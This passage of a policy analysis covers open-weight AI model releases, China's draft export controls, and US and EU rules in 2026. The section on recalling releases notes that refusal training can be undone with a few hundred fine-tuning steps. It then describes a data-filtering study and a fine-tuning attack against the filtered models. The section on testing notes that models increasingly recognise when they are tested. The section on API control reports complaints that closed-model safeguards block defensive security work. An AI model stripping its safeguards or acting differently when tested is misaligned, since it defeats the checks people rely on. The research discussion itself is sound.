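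The organisation would also soon have to pay to pretrain another model. Thinking Machines released Inkling in July 2026. Two weeks later, the company's Inkling Small scored within a point of it with less than a third of the parameters. The second generation followed in November.

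## What would happen if major open-weight releases stopped

Few groups have to pay to pretrain a replacement for an ageing base model, because another developer has usually published a newer one for free. This depends on a small number of companies continuing to publish their models.

### A few suppliers

Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, tracked about 1,500 open language models on Hugging Face and counted which ones people used as the base for new fine-tunes and adapters. Alibaba's Qwen family was the base for 1% of these fine-tunes and adapters in January 2024 and 69% in February 2026. Qwen made up nearly all of Chinese developers' 70% share that month.

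February 2026 probably flatters Alibaba, which released Qwen3.5 that month. From May 2025 onwards Qwen's usual share was 40% or more. The count also leaves out fine-tunes that companies keep private, and it relies on uploaders naming the model they started from. Other measures point to the same few companies, though not always to Alibaba:

| Measure | Largest supplier | Share |
|---|---|---|
| New fine-tunes and adapters, February 2026 | Alibaba | 69% |
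| Downloads of models under 10 billion parameters | Alibaba | 44% |
| Downloads of models above 250 billion parameters | DeepSeek | 47% |
| Open-model use on OpenRouter, January 2026 | DeepSeek | 31% |

OpenRouter passes users' requests to models that many companies host. Its figures cover only the ten most-used open models each month.

Meta's Llama shows what happens when one large supplier cuts back. Llama accounted for 44% of new fine-tunes in August 2024, but Meta released few open models after Llama 4 in April 2025. On OpenRouter, Llama had 37% of open-model use in January 2025, but by August it had no models in the top ten. People who fine-tune models switched more slowly, and Llama still accounted for 11% of new fine-tunes in February 2026. Users could leave Llama easily because Qwen and DeepSeek were available, but a general halt to releases would take that option away.

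### Companies that have closed and opened their models

On 16 November 2026 Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max, its best model, with 2.4 trillion parameters, selling access to it without releasing the weights. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) presented this as a break with earlier Qwen flagships, although Epoch AI lists Qwen3-Max, from September 2025, as available only through an API. According to TecAdmin's *Qwen4-Max Released* (2026), Alibaba promised to publish smaller Qwen4 models. On 4 December TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) reported the release of the first of them, which people can run on their own machines.

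In April 2026, Meta replaced Llama with Muse Spark, which it offered only as a service. In August, however, it released Muse Glimmer with open weights, as the Hindustan Times reported.

Other companies outside China also publish weights, but rarely those of their best models. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b two days before GPT-5 in August 2025, and the open model scored 9 points lower on Epoch AI's capability index. Mistral publishes Large 4. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that Nvidia publishes its Nemotron models and in March 2026 set up a coalition with Mistral, Thinking Machines and others to build open models. Google, by contrast, had released no new Gemma models since April, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

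A chip shortage can also delay releases that a developer wants to make. The clearest recent example is Zhipu's reported delays, which followed tighter American rules on renting chips to Chinese companies.

### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's list of prohibited and restricted exports. Of these, 23 concern AI. Developers would need a licence to export the core technology of a large model, including its weights, source code and design, if the model met any one of three thresholds. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) worked out what each would cover:

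| Threshold | Chinese models that met it in October 2026 | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute | None; the largest used about 2 × 10²⁵ | Understates models that use only a few of their experts at a time |
| At least 2 trillion parameters | Four, including Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max | A developer can build a model just below the line |
| Among the global top ten in performance, usage, safety, training efficiency or another measure | Unclear | The draft names no ranking body, and rankings disagree |

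The size threshold matters most for now. DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Zhipu had no model above it, but ChinaTalk expects their next ones to cross it. *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Alibaba announced plans in September for models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters. The ranking threshold could cover a much smaller model simply because it is popular.

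The draft's thresholds would cover China's largest open releases, but its exemptions could allow such releases to continue. According to the law firm Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), the controls would not apply to AI technology already in the public domain through open-source release. New open releases of restricted technology could qualify for automatic licences. Customers abroad could keep using a restricted model through an API, but running it on foreign servers would count as an export. Alex Colville, an analyst of Chinese AI quoted by Shivam, said it was unclear what automatic approval would mean in practice.

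One part of the announcement took effect immediately, and since 16 October exporters have had to register any listed technology before sending it abroad. Licensing a model's weights to foreign users requires registration, according to the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (*技术出口目录修订（上篇）*, 2026), and companies cannot yet rely on the proposed exemptions. The registration form also includes a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open releases.

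The consultation closed on 15 November, and the ministries do not appear to have issued a final text by early December. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the changes as a proposal on 3 December. In the meantime, the state newspaper Global Times defended the changes as routine in *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026) and wrote that automatic licensing amounted to immediate approval on filing.

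Developers began to adjust before the rules were final. The reporters Ding and Anderson found that Tencent and Moonshot had reduced the offensive hacking abilities of their newest models before release. Moonshot still published Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the draft has changed Moonshot's releases without stopping them. The draft may speed up some releases, because anything published before the final rules take effect should fall under the public-domain exemption.

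Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max the day after the consultation closed. The timing proves little, because companies have an ordinary commercial reason to charge for their best models.

### How quickly downloaded models would age

A halt would not affect models that have already been released. Anyone who has downloaded Kimi K3 could keep running and training it, and this would remain legal under China's draft. But a model that never changes falls further behind as closed models improve.

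Epoch AI estimates that between January and May 2026 the best open models trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points on its capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks. The best closed models have been gaining about 14 points a year. If every release stopped and the closed models kept that pace, the gap after t years would be

gap = 8 + 14t

After one year the gap would be 22 points, about the difference between GPT-4.1 (137.6) and GPT-5.5 Pro (159.4), which OpenAI released a year apart.

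Epoch AI also puts the current lag at four months, although at 14 points a year, an 8-point gap would be nearly seven months. The figures differ because closed models improve in jumps. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on its release in April 2026, only five months after Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score. Three days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 8 points higher than Kimi K2.6.

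Estimates of the lag vary with the method and the field:

| Source | Estimated lag of open models |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026, cybersecurity only | 6 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026, cited by Tom's Hardware | 3 to 6 months |
| Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* | 6 to 18 months throughout |

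The 8-point starting gap dates from the spring, and the gap may be larger now. If it started at 12 points, it would reach 26 after a year. If it started at 8 but closed developers gained only 7 points a year, it would reach 15.

Owners of old models could make up some of the difference by improving them. To put an enhancement on the same scale, assume, as in the estimate of what DeepSeek would lose without distillation, that a year of frontier progress is worth a tenfold increase in compute. An enhancement with a compute-equivalent gain of G is then worth 14 × log₁₀ G points on the tasks it helps:

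| Time since the halt | Gap with no enhancement | With a gain of 5 | With a gain of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | −2 | −6 |
| 6 months | 15 | 5 | 1 |
| 1 year | 22 | 12 | 8 |
| 2 years | 36 | 26 | 22 |

A negative number means that the enhanced open model is ahead of the closed one, as with the fine-tuned chemistry models that beat GPT-4. In this calculation, a fivefold gain equals about eight months of frontier progress, and a tenfold gain equals a year. Once that time has passed, the owner of a frozen model needs another gain of the same size to stay level.

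The last two columns are optimistic in several ways. They apply only to tasks that the enhancement helps, and users of closed models can also add better prompts and scaffolds. Developers of today's open models have already done much of the post-training. For example, Cognition's further RL on Kimi K3 added only about 5 points on coding benchmarks.

OpenAI's record sets a rough upper limit on how much post-training can improve a fixed base model. If Kourabi and Patel are right that OpenAI built everything from o1 to GPT-5 on GPT-4o's base model, post-training alone raised that base's score on Epoch AI's index from 129.4 (the November 2024 version of GPT-4o) to 150.0. That gain of nearly 21 points is almost enough to close the one-year gap. But much of it came from turning a chatbot into a reasoning model, which the developers of today's leading open models have already done. OpenAI also used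 far more RL compute than any small group could buy.

### If only the largest Chinese models stopped

If Beijing refused licences for models above 2 trillion parameters, or Moonshot followed Alibaba in keeping its flagship closed, Kimi K3.1 Pro would probably remain the best open model for a while, until a smaller one overtook it.

Catching up could take weeks or many months. In April, Zhipu's GLM-5.1 was less than 2 points behind Kimi K2.6 on Epoch AI's index. By November, on the Artificial Analysis index, Kimi K3.1 Pro was at least 13 points ahead of the next open models, from DeepSeek, Zhipu and Thinking Machines. Those companies would still be releasing new models, so users would face a delay, but the gap would not keep growing as it does in the table.

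Companies that build on the largest open-weight models would lose the most. Cursor started from Kimi K2.5 and Cognition from Kimi K3, and a company doing the same in the future would have to start from a weaker base. Cloud companies outside China would lose a product to host. Hobbyists and most academics can't run models of that size, so they would lose little directly, although they might lose the models' outputs as training data.

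API access would replace some of what was lost. Alibaba charges $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens for Qwen4-Max, and the draft controls don't restrict API access. But customers couldn't run their own large-scale RL on the model the way Cursor did on Kimi K2.5.

Users would probably accept American replacements. Lambert and Brand compare a model's downloads with those of the tenth most-downloaded model of similar size at the same age. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b still had 20 times as many downloads as this benchmark after six months, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super had 19 times as many after two weeks. DeepSeek V3.2 stayed below the benchmark throughout. However, downloads reflect interest more than quality, and both American models are well under a tenth of Kimi K3's size.

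This mild case could become severe if regulators used the ranking threshold to hold back the leading models from DeepSeek and Zhipu, which are the strongest substitutes. The best new open models would then come from Thinking Machines, Mistral and Nvidia.

### If all frontier-scale releases stopped

In this scenario, developers everywhere stop publishing models with more than about 100 billion parameters but keep releasing small ones, as Alibaba is now doing. Most people who download models would hardly notice at first, because about three quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked were of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

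Organisations that need a strong general model under their own control would lose out. Hugging Face was in this position when closed models refused to analyse an attacker's code. A bank that may not send data outside, or a government that worries about being cut off, would have to choose between an ageing model and a foreign API. The first column of the table applies in full to these users, with a gap of 22 points after a year.

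Fine-tuning the old large models would help on narrow subjects but much less on new tasks that the models always fail. Distillation from closed models could add training examples of harder work, where their developers' defences and terms allow it.

The gap with the closed frontier would eventually stop growing, because small models would overtake the last large open models released. If Osman is right that models running on a gaming card will take about 18 months to match GLM-5.2, and GLM-5.2 was four months behind the closed frontier, small models would trail by about 22 months, and the gap would level off near 26 points. This assumes that companies keep improving the small models they give away. A company such as Alibaba could do that by training them on the outputs of its own closed flagship.

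Replacing the large open-weight models would require a new supplier with a reason to publish. Mistral and Thinking Machines already train models of about a trillion parameters, so the expertise exists outside China, but in this scenario they have stopped publishing too. An organisation would need well over $100 million a year to compete with the best open models that exist now.

### If every release stopped

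A complete halt would affect everyone who fine-tunes models. Nothing would limit the gap, which would reach 36 points after two years and 50 after three.

Some users of open-weight models would lose more than others. A company that uses a small model to sort invoices could carry on for years, since the task doesn't get harder. A coding assistant would go out of date quickly as programming tools changed. Its owner could supply new documentation through retrieval or, at greater expense, continue pretraining the model on recent code. Researchers who study how models work internally would have only increasingly outdated models to examine, because no API gives them the access they need.

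Small groups would come to depend on closed models, mostly through prompting, because OpenAI is ending its fine-tuning service. Closed developers might add better customisation to attract them. They would also face less pressure to keep prices low, since customers could no longer threaten to switch to a free model of similar quality.

Lambert considered a related case in Interconnects, the removal of nearly all Chinese open models from the American market. He expected new models to take six months or more to build and gain a following. He thought countless researchers would have moved to closed platforms or other subjects by then, and the community around open models might never recover. In the table, the gap is 15 points six months into a halt. Newcomers have usually started below the best existing open model, as Arcee and Thinking Machines did, so a replacement would slow the decline but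 not restore the old position.

A complete halt is also the least likely of these cases, because every capable developer in several countries would have to stop releasing weights at the same time. One company or public programme willing to pay to train a strong model and release its weights could end it.

### Competing forecasts

Some analysts expect the strongest Chinese models to become closed-weight. Mark Witzke, who researches US–China technology policy, told the South China Morning Post in July that China might judge such models too dangerous to release, especially openly, once they approached the abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos in hacking and biology (Shen, 2026).

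Lambert reaches a similar conclusion for commercial reasons. In Interconnects, he argues that competing at the frontier costs billions of dollars and that very few businesses earn money from giving models away. Nvidia is the exception, because people who build on open models buy its chips. He expects fewer companies to fund large open models, and he expects the gap between open and closed models to grow as closed developers train on data from specialised fields, such as law and healthcare, that is not on the public web. He thinks open models should be small, cheap and very good at a few tasks.

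Webster (2026) explains in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing has tolerated open releases so far because they put Chinese technology into workflows around the world, help start-ups attract investors and staff, and undercut expensive American services. He doubts that fear of political dissent would end them, because the state already monitors the internet closely and the best models need costly hardware. He thinks a cyber threat to China's own interests could end them, but none had done so by August. After the draft export controls appeared, the columnist Catherine Thorbecke argued in The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) that Beijing was making clear it could shut off the supply, but was not doing so. The Commerce Ministry says the controls will encourage open-source development, according to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech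 export controls aim to ensure safety*.

The autumn's events fit a partial closure better than a general one. Alibaba kept its largest model and published a small one, while Moonshot published a very large model with weaker hacking abilities. If companies continue this way, small groups will keep getting new base models small enough for them to run, and firms like Cognition will be most at risk. The next flagships from DeepSeek and Zhipu will test whether the closure stays partial, since ChinaTalk expects both to exceed 2 trillion parameters. If their developers can publish the weights just by registering, the controls will have changed little. If both models appear only through an API, the first of the three cases will have begun.

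## Where control over the spread of capability lies

China's draft controls would apply to the weights of a few very large models. Other governments and companies control other inputs that a small group might need. Each control matters only if it restricts the input that holds the group back.

| If the scarce input is | Someone could act on | Who decides | How fast it works | Can they undo it? | Who else it affects |
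|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The decision to publish | The developer, or its government | At once | Not after publication | Everyone who builds on open models |
| Weights | Protection against theft | The developer | Months of work | Precautions yes, a theft no | The developer's own staff and schedule |
| Weights | Export licences for weights | Governments | Weeks to months | Yes, but only for models still unpublished | Foreign cloud companies and their customers |
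| Outputs of closed models | Customer checks and monitoring at the API | The developer, sometimes under government orders | Within a day | Yes | Legitimate customers |
| Compute | Chip exports and chip rental | Mainly the US government | Days in law, months in its effect on models | Yes, though buyers may have changed suppliers | Data centres in third countries, users of Chinese open models |
| Skill | Almost nothing | Nobody | – | – | – |

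Most of these controls don't affect someone who fine-tunes a 30-billion-parameter model on a gaming card, because that person needs neither an API account nor an export licence. But they can only do this if a developer has published the weights, so for small groups the decision to publish comes before all the other controls.

### Why a developer cannot recall a release

A company that publishes its model's weights can no longer ban a user, repair a faulty safeguard or switch the model off, because everyone who downloads them has a complete copy that works without the company.

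Training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't control how people use it once they have downloaded the weights, because they can train the refusals away. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that people could consistently undo existing protections with a few hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer. One explanation is that fine-tuning usually makes only shallow changes to a model's behaviour and leaves the underlying knowledge in place, so a little more training can make that knowledge accessible again.

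*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that the US Commerce Department told Anthropic on 12 June 2026 that it needed a licence to let any foreign national use Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all its customers worldwide. It could do this because it hosted the models. A similar order could not have withdrawn Kimi K3 after Moonshot published its weights on 27 July.

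Governments have some control over who can use the largest open models. Most users of Kimi K3, for example, rely on rented hardware, so a government could cut many of them off by forbidding local companies to host it. Hosts in other countries could still offer the model, and anyone with a suitable server could still run it. Governments don't have this option for a model that fits on a laptop.

### Filtering the training data before a release

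The developer therefore has to act before publishing the weights. It can test the model, and it can fine-tune it the way an attacker would to see how dangerous it becomes, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. It can also try to keep the model from ever learning certain things, an approach O'Brien and colleagues tested.

They chose biology that bears on biological weapons and trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. One model saw all the text. For the others, they filtered the data in up to two stages:

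1. A language model drew up a list of key terms from 24,453 scientific documents on the subject. Software searched every training document for these terms and kept any document that contained fewer than two.
2. A small classifier, which they had trained partly on examples labelled by experts, read the remaining documents and decided which ones to drop.

The strictest version skipped the classifier and dropped everything the word search had flagged, about 8% of the main dataset. Filtering with both stages used less than 1% as much computation as training the model. It took a day and a half on 80 H100 chips, which would cost about $6,000 to $12,000 at $2 to $4 per chip-hour. Filtering a dataset as large as Inkling's, which is about 80 times bigger, would cost $0.5 million to $1 million if the cost grew in proportion to the dataset's size.

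O'Brien and colleagues measured the models' knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on related but harmless facts. The test is flawed because always picking the longest answer scores 46%, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the options never appear together, and on it the filtered models did no better than chance. The filtered models showed no loss on tests of common sense, reading, and general knowledge outside biology.

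The researchers then attacked the models by fine-tuning each one on the same 24,453 documents for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models still resisted the attack, which involved more than ten times as much training as earlier protections had survived. Ordinary fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text didn't restore the missing knowledge, although it quickly weakened circuit breaking, the main rival method, which trains a model to scramble its own processing of harmful material.

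This attack is small in absolute terms. It took about 17 hours on two H200 chips, or $70 to $140 at the same prices, and the extra mathematical text in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* was 33 times longer than the text the attack used. O'Brien and colleagues accept that an attacker who can afford 100 steps can afford thousands more. They think the obstacle would be getting good training material. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would be harder to assemble. If they are right, filtering leaves outsiders with a base model that is weak in one subject, and training data for that subject becomes the scarce input.

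The method has several other limits:

- The filtered models could use dangerous information when it was in the prompt, so a search tool could supply what the training data had left out. Circuit breaking helped with this, but no defence withstood fine-tuning and supplied passages together. O'Brien and colleagues note that anyone with such a search tool could also read the passages without a model.
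- Filtering appears to work for precise facts that come from a small share of documents. Other researchers found that removing toxic text did not reliably produce well-behaved models.
- The models were small and worse than other open models of their size. Nobody knows from this study whether a much stronger model could work out the missing facts from the rest of biology.

Hacking would probably be harder to filter out than virology, because it draws on the same programming skill that customers want. A developer might remove descriptions of particular attacks, but a model that repairs software well will still have learned a lot about how software fails.

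Filtering would also help if somebody stole the weights, since the thief would get a model with the same gap. Stronger security can delay a theft but offers no protection once the weights are stolen.

### Control at the API

If small groups get most of their capability from closed models, developers' checks on their customers matter more than any measure applied to weights. Developers can change these checks quickly. For example, Anthropic and OpenAI strengthened their defences against distillation within a few months.

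Governments have begun to use the same point of control, though their legal authority to do so is uncertain. The June order imposed a licence requirement through an official letter to one company, a method export rules already allowed. But nobody has settled whether a company "exports" anything when a foreigner sends a prompt and gets a reply, according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog. Export law developed for transfers of fixed information between known parties, as an article in Just Security explains, whereas a chatbot produces new text on demand for users the company may not be able to identify.

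Two people told CNBC in July that the White House had started deciding which companies could use the newest American models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). A White House official denied that the White House approves companies' releases.

These controls work by refusing service, which also affects honest users. The June order took the models away from Americans as well as foreigners. Security researchers have complained that the safeguards on leading closed models block defensive work, according to *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models* in The Indian Express. Control at the API is also limited because users who are refused can switch to an open model, as Hugging Face did with a Chinese one after the July break-in. They lose only the difference in capability between the closed model and the best open one.

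### Control over chips and rented computing

In November 2026 the US government extended its chip controls to cover renting out computing power. BIS (2026), the export-control agency of the Commerce Department, said the new rule was meant to stop companies from getting around the restrictions through data centres in third countries. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the agency had previously advised that its rules did not cover such rentals, because the customer receives no goods, software or technology.

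According to the law firm's account and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who supplies advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides a large amount of computing to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance". An Nvidia H100 counts for about 15,800 units, so the threshold is around 760 H100s, a little over a third of the number of chips DeepSeek used to train V3. The threshold applies to the combined computing a data centre provides to all such customers, and linked data centres count as one.

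The controls also reach chips that have already left the United States. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a foreign data centre needs permission if it later starts renting its chips to these customers on that scale. Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Chips are easier to control than weights in this respect, because a government can change the rules for a machine sold years ago.

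Two rented servers or a hobbyist's graphics card fall far below the threshold. But the rule could affect a small Chinese company if a data centre turned away all Chinese customers to avoid the paperwork. It would affect small groups elsewhere mainly through the developers of the base models they use. Many people fine-tune Qwen, so slower pretraining in China would leave them with fewer new base models.

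Chip controls also become less effective as China builds its own chips. *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) reports that systems from Alibaba and Huawei could run Kimi K3 when it came out. Freedom Bunker's *DeepSeek Is Now Designing Huawei’s AI Chips* (2026), a reposted commentary, relays a report in The Information that Huawei engineers had spent a long time in DeepSeek's offices designing future chips. It is unclear whether those chips will be good enough, and plentiful enough, to replace Nvidia's for the largest training runs.

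### Control over skill

Researchers have already published LoRA, QLoRA, the main RL algorithms and many complete training recipes, and nobody can withdraw them. A government could restrict future papers or prevent experts from working abroad, but this would seriously harm its own research, and a group with $1 million can already do a great deal with what is public.

Particular datasets are easier to control. O'Brien and colleagues released their models and filtering code but withheld the text they had filtered out, and the WMDP document collection is available only to people who register. Such restrictions could slow work on a few dangerous subjects, but they would make no difference to somebody who wants a better coding assistant.

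### The argument over open weights

Much of the current debate goes back to two papers. Seger and colleagues argued in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) that some future models might be too dangerous to publish, at least at first, and that developers could achieve many of the benefits of openness in other ways, such as giving selected researchers access. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argued in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that people should measure a release's marginal risk, meaning the harm it makes possible beyond what people could already do with closed models, web searches and other existing tools. They found too little evidence to assess this risk for most kinds of misuse.

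Marginal risk is the right test for a single release, but it can mislead when releases come one after another. Suppose open models gain 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index and six releases take the lead in turn. Each adds two or three points, so each developer can truthfully call its contribution small, but the best model anyone can download improves by 14 points over the year.

In July 2026 reports that American officials might ban Chinese open models set off a new round. Twenty-five companies and organisations signed the letter in Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), among them Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, IBM and Hugging Face. The later list in Microsoft's copy of the letter has more than 200 names, including Google, Amazon and OpenAI. The signatories accept that a developer loses control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. They argue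 against prohibition on these grounds:

- Start-ups, universities and public bodies can build on strong models without pretraining their own, and customers aren't tied to one supplier.
- Defenders against AI-assisted hacking need models as capable as the attackers'.
- Closed models can fail, or suffer break-ins, in ways that outsiders can't see, and relying on a few of them makes each failure worse.

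Many of the signatories, including Nvidia and Cognition, make money from open models. OpenAI signed although it had been warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026).

Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out its position on 27 July. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban and that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He also thinks a ban on American companies' use of Chinese models would be pointless, because the people he worries about are not legitimate American businesses. His greatest fear is an authoritarian government with the most powerful AI, and such a government could keep its model secret. Instead, he wants tighter controls on chips, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable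 model, open or closed, with exemptions for weaker ones.

Amodei disagrees with the letter about defence. He argues that in biology an attacker with a capable model might act quickly, while producing a defence takes years. No evidence settles the question, and the answer may differ for software, where a defender can sometimes repair a flaw in hours.

Anthropic has a commercial interest too, since it sells closed models. Axios reports that critics, including the Trump adviser David Sacks, see a risk of regulatory capture, in which safety rules protect the largest companies from competitors. That criticism would apply more to rules for open models alone than to tests for all models above a threshold. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), finds Anthropic's concerns about cyberattacks credible but warns that restrictions could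 favour large companies without stopping sophisticated attackers. It also notes that some professionals need open models to handle sensitive data or run authorised security tests.

Mandatory testing faces a practical difficulty. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that reliable testing before release has become harder, because models more often recognise when they are being tested. A company that discovers a dangerous ability after release can respond if it runs the model through an API, but not if it has published the weights. Tests of open models would also have to cover what outsiders could add by fine-tuning. The report doesn't recommend a policy. It describes a dilemma for governments, which may lock in measures that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed if they wait for firm evidence.

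The Chinese government wants both openness and control. At a conference in Shanghai in July, Xi Jinping called for open source and sharing, but also for security and "controllability". Webster traces the call for open source to a 2017 plan, which predates today's language models, and thinks Beijing has not resolved the tension between openness and control. He has no doubt that the government could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, by law or otherwise. The draft export controls would give it a formal way to do so.

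### American and European rules in December 2026

The United States does not require developers to get a licence or test a model before publishing its weights. A January 2025 export rule created a control on weights, but only for closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips*. Open weights were not covered because they counted as published. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and the November 2026 rule on chip rental formally removed the category for weights.

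US federal testing of AI models is voluntary. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess leading models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). The testing framework that the White House showed companies in August leaves out American open-weight models, though they might need testing later if their abilities improved sharply, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, which relayed American reports. The accord that six companies signed in September is also voluntary (Crowell & Moring, 2026, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*). In practice, American policy is therefore stricter towards closed models, which developers can withdraw after release, than towards open-weight models, which they can't.

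The US government limits some uses of Chinese models. According to Freedom Bunker, an order published in October requires civilian federal agencies to remove DeepSeek's products, including other companies' software built on its models, but doesn't affect private use. The administration has also considered making companies disclose which Chinese models they use, Reuters reported in Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. Airbnb, for example, uses Qwen in customer service. American officials had not restricted Chinese AI companies themselves.

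Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). As adopted in 2024, the Act exempts freely licensed open models from the documentation requirement but not from the other two. The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Inkling would probably be just over that threshold, and DeepSeek-V3 is well below it.

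*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the Commission sent its first binding requests for information on 29 August. Some concerned safety and security, and others went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance. A market restriction could stop the developer and European hosts from offering an open-weight model, but it could not remove copies that people had already downloaded.

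Most small groups that improve open models do not take on the developer's legal duties. Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, someone who modifies a model generally becomes responsible as its developer only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less than that, although Cursor's training of Composer 2 would far exceed the limit.
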